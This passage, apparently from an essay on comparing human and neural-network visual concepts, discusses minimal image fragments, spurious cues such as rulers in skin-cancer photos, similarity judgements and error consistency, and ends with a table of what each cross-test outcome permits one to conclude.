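Even a fair test supports conclusions only about the systems tested. Firestone's example of a deep difference was judging whether two shapes are the same. People learned one such problem from six examples, while the best of nine networks stayed near chance after a million. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* later trained a larger network, which had already learned from ImageNet, on 28,000 examples. It solved the same-different problems with high accuracy, so the earlier failure was specific to particular networks and training methods. With only 1,000 examples,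 the larger network still did worse on these than on spatial problems, but people come to the task with a lifetime of visual experience.

Researchers can also be unfair to a machine by comparing it with an idealised person. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Cameron Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation". Anyone who expects a model to name every human-minimal fragment makes this mistake, since new groups of people do not name them all either.

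### One concept, different cues

The third premise is not always true. A doctor can recognise measles from the rash, and a laboratory technician can recognise it from antibodies in a blood sample. If the technician were shown the rash and the doctor the raw laboratory readings, both might fail this cross-test, yet they have the same disease in mind. They identify mostly the same patients, and when they disagree, both accept that one of them has made a mistake.

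If different cues meant different concepts, even two very similar networks would have different concepts of a bird. A retrained copy of ResNet18 mostly failed on the pixels that were enough for the original, although the two networks share a design and a training set and are about equally accurate. One could accept that they have different concepts, which would count against the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for small classifiers. But then a mismatch between people and machines would not show a difference specific to them.

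### When the cue and the object come apart

The doctor and the technician agree because the same virus causes both the rash and the antibodies. Many of the cues that classifiers use have no such connection to the object. In the skin cancer photographs, the ruler was there because a dermatologist was already suspicious. A classifier that relies on rulers will tend to misclassify a harmless mole photographed beside a ruler, or a melanoma photographed without one.

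This is the best reply to the measles example. Carter and colleagues make a version of it when they warn that a model relying on a benchmark's own patterns may behave unexpectedly on pictures from another source. If so, humans and models that use different cues will also differ in the range of pictures they can recognise.

In *Five points to check*, a ResNet-50 learned to tell closed outlines from open ones with 99.95 percent accuracy, compared with 88 percent for people. But its accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines, whereas people scored 91 percent when the lines were white instead of black. The network's high accuracy on the original pictures therefore didn't show that it had learned what "closed" means.

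The researchers, citing Firestone, add that it is equally hard to prove that the network does not understand the concept, since unfamiliar lines might interfere with an ability it has. This is a reasonable caution about the network's internal representations, but it does not change the practical finding that the network's answers on such pictures cannot be trusted.

The third premise should therefore be weakened to say that two systems with the same concept may use different cues, as long as those cues still pick out the same cases when circumstances change. A mismatch in fragments cannot show that this condition fails, but the researcher can use it to decide what to vary. If patches of sky are enough for a model to answer "traffic light", the researcher can show it skies with no traffic light, and traffic lights in front of a brick wall. Whole photographs are best for this because they avoid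 the objection that blanked images are unfamiliar to the model. If the model labels the empty skies "traffic light", it applies the label to cases that humans would not, which is a much stronger finding than any overlap score.

People also make mistakes when an object's appearance is misleading. Someone may call a wax apple an apple, but they take the answer back after biting into it, because looking like an apple was only evidence of being one. A plain classifier cannot revise its label this way, and nothing it does distinguishes what looks like an apple to it from what it counts as an apple. A multimodal model might revise its answer when told that the apple is wax, so researchers should test its revised answer as well as its first before concluding that its concept covers a different range of things from the human one.

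### What a match leaves open

A match does not prove that people and a model have the same concept. They may recognise each other's fragments without being able to use the same cues, and even if they can use the same cues, their concepts may differ.

Humans and models may rely on the same cues because they have seen similar pictures. Photographers like to show an eagle's head, and many people have seen more eagles in photographs than in the sky, so both people and a model trained on such photographs could learn to need the head. The match would then reflect how people take pictures and might disappear for a model trained on footage from automatic wildlife cameras. This matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which concerns learners that share a world but not necessarily a set of photographs. Researchers could test this explanation by training models on pictures from very different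 sources and checking whether they still recognise the smallest fragments that humans recognise.

The object itself can also force a match. If nearly everything that distinguishes an eagle from other birds is in its head, any system that can tell them apart will need the head. A model that has learned "eagle's head" rather than "eagle" will recognise every fragment that shows a head, and people will recognise all of the model's fragments. The difference appears only with an eagle that has tucked its head under its wing, or with a carved head on a flagpole. A match is stronger evidence of a shared concept when the object offers several good cues and people and the model still rely on the same ones.

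Even complete agreement between humans and models would not show that they work the same way internally. Wentworth and Lorell cite the philosopher Quine on the general problem that different models can make exactly the same predictions with different internal structures. Hidden differences that never affect an answer don't matter to someone who cares only about a concept's range, cues and inferences, but they do matter to someone who wants to find the concept inside the network and use it as a goal.

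### What similarity judgements test

The evidence for human-like concepts in models comes mostly from similarity judgements. In the usual task, a person sees three pictures and picks the odd one out. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) explains that the two remaining pictures must be closer to each other in that person's concepts than either is to the one picked. Researchers can compare a network's internal activations for the three pictures and treat the least similar picture as its choice. Random guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time.

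The similarity test measures how whole objects relate to one another. This is closest to the inferential side of a concept, since we tend to extend what we know about dogs to wolves before we extend it to hammers. The test does not show which part of a picture led to the answer. A model trained only on text can pass it by judging from the names that a dog is more like a wolf than like a hammer, but it cannot take the fragment test because it cannot process image crops.

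Similar choices can also have different reasons. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared how people and the neural network VGG16 judged the similarity of pictures of 1,854 objects. The two sets of similarities correlated moderately (0.55). The researchers then identified the properties that best predicted the choices of people and of the network. People's choices depended mainly on meaning, such as whether something is food, while the network's depended more on appearance, such as whether it is round or green. In a sizeable share of cases, the network made the same choice as people based on different properties.

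One property in the network looked like "animal" but also applied strongly to cages and mesh, and only weakly to some animals. A plausible reason is that many photographs show animals behind bars. The similarity score alone would not have revealed this, but a fragment search might, if the network labelled a piece of mesh as an animal.

A model that fails the similarity test can still draw the boundaries of a category much as people do, while missing how categories relate. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, found that a standard vision transformer placed lizards close to some plants because of their texture, colour or background. On comparisons between broad categories, it agreed with people 36 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Yet classifiers of this type spotted the picture from a different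 class at least 82 percent of the time.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then adjusted several models to imitate human similarity judgements. Agreement on broad categories rose to between 66 and 69 percent, and the models also became more accurate on photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them. This suggests that the relations between concepts affect how a model handles new cases. Running the cross-test on the same models before and after the adjustment would show whether the cues they use also change.

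In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed people examples of what activates a feature inside a vision model, then asked them to click where the feature would respond in a new picture. People did better with models whose broad categories resembled human ones, and with features that respond to a small area. Neither a model's accuracy nor its agreement with people on fine visual similarity predicted how well people did. The study covers only six models, so the pattern is tentative. Also, a feature that people can locate is not necessarily enough for the model to reach its decision.

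### What shared errors test

If two observers use the same cues, they should tend to fail on the same pictures. Error consistency, the measure that Athreya and Malladi applied to silhouettes, tests this. Let *a* and *b* be the accuracies of the two observers. If their errors were unrelated, the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong would be

*e* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

If the observed share is *o*, error consistency is

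κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Suppose a person and a model are each right on 80 percent of the pictures. If their errors were unrelated, the expected proportion of pictures that both get right or both get wrong would be *e* = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If the actual proportion is 0.84, then κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

Error consistency uses pictures with nothing blanked out, so it avoids the objection about unfamiliar inputs. It can show that both observers find the same pictures hard, but not why. For example, a dark photograph might hide the beak from one observer and the outline of the wing from the other, so both fail for different reasons. The measure also requires enough errors. If both observers are always right, *e* is 1 and κ is undefined. If each makes only two errors in a hundred pictures, κ depends on whether those errors fall on the same pictures.

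A model can match people's similarity judgements and still make different errors, because representing eagles as similar to hawks does not help it find an eagle in a cluttered scene. It can also make the same errors as people while relying on different cues, as with the dark photograph. Minimal fragments can help in comparing errors because they produce many failures near the limit of recognition. Calculating κ on crops just above and below the human limit would show whether a model fails on the same crops as people, not just on the same number.

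### What each outcome permits

The table applies when people and the model both recognise the whole pictures and their own fragments, random fragments of the same size score much lower, and people have had some practice with the format. If any of these conditions is not met, a failure may be due more to the test than to the systems.

| Outcome of the cross-test | Strongest conclusion it permits | What would take it further |
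|---|---|---|
| People and the model recognise each other's fragments | Each can use the evidence that is enough for the other, so this test gives no reason to deny a shared concept | Pictures from other sources, and cases where the shared cue appears without the object |
| The model recognises the human fragments, but people fail on the model's | The model can use human evidence and also accepts evidence that people cannot use | Whole pictures with the model's cue but not the object; if the model still gives the label, its range is wider than the human one |
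| People recognise the model's fragments, but the model fails on the human ones | The model's evidence makes sense to people, but it cannot use some evidence that they can | Whole pictures in which only the missing cue is visible; if the model fails there too, its range is narrower |
| Neither recognises the other's fragments | People and the model can decide on different evidence for these pictures, which is compatible with one concept, as with the doctor and the technician | Pictures that separate each side's cue from the object; only different answers there show a different range |
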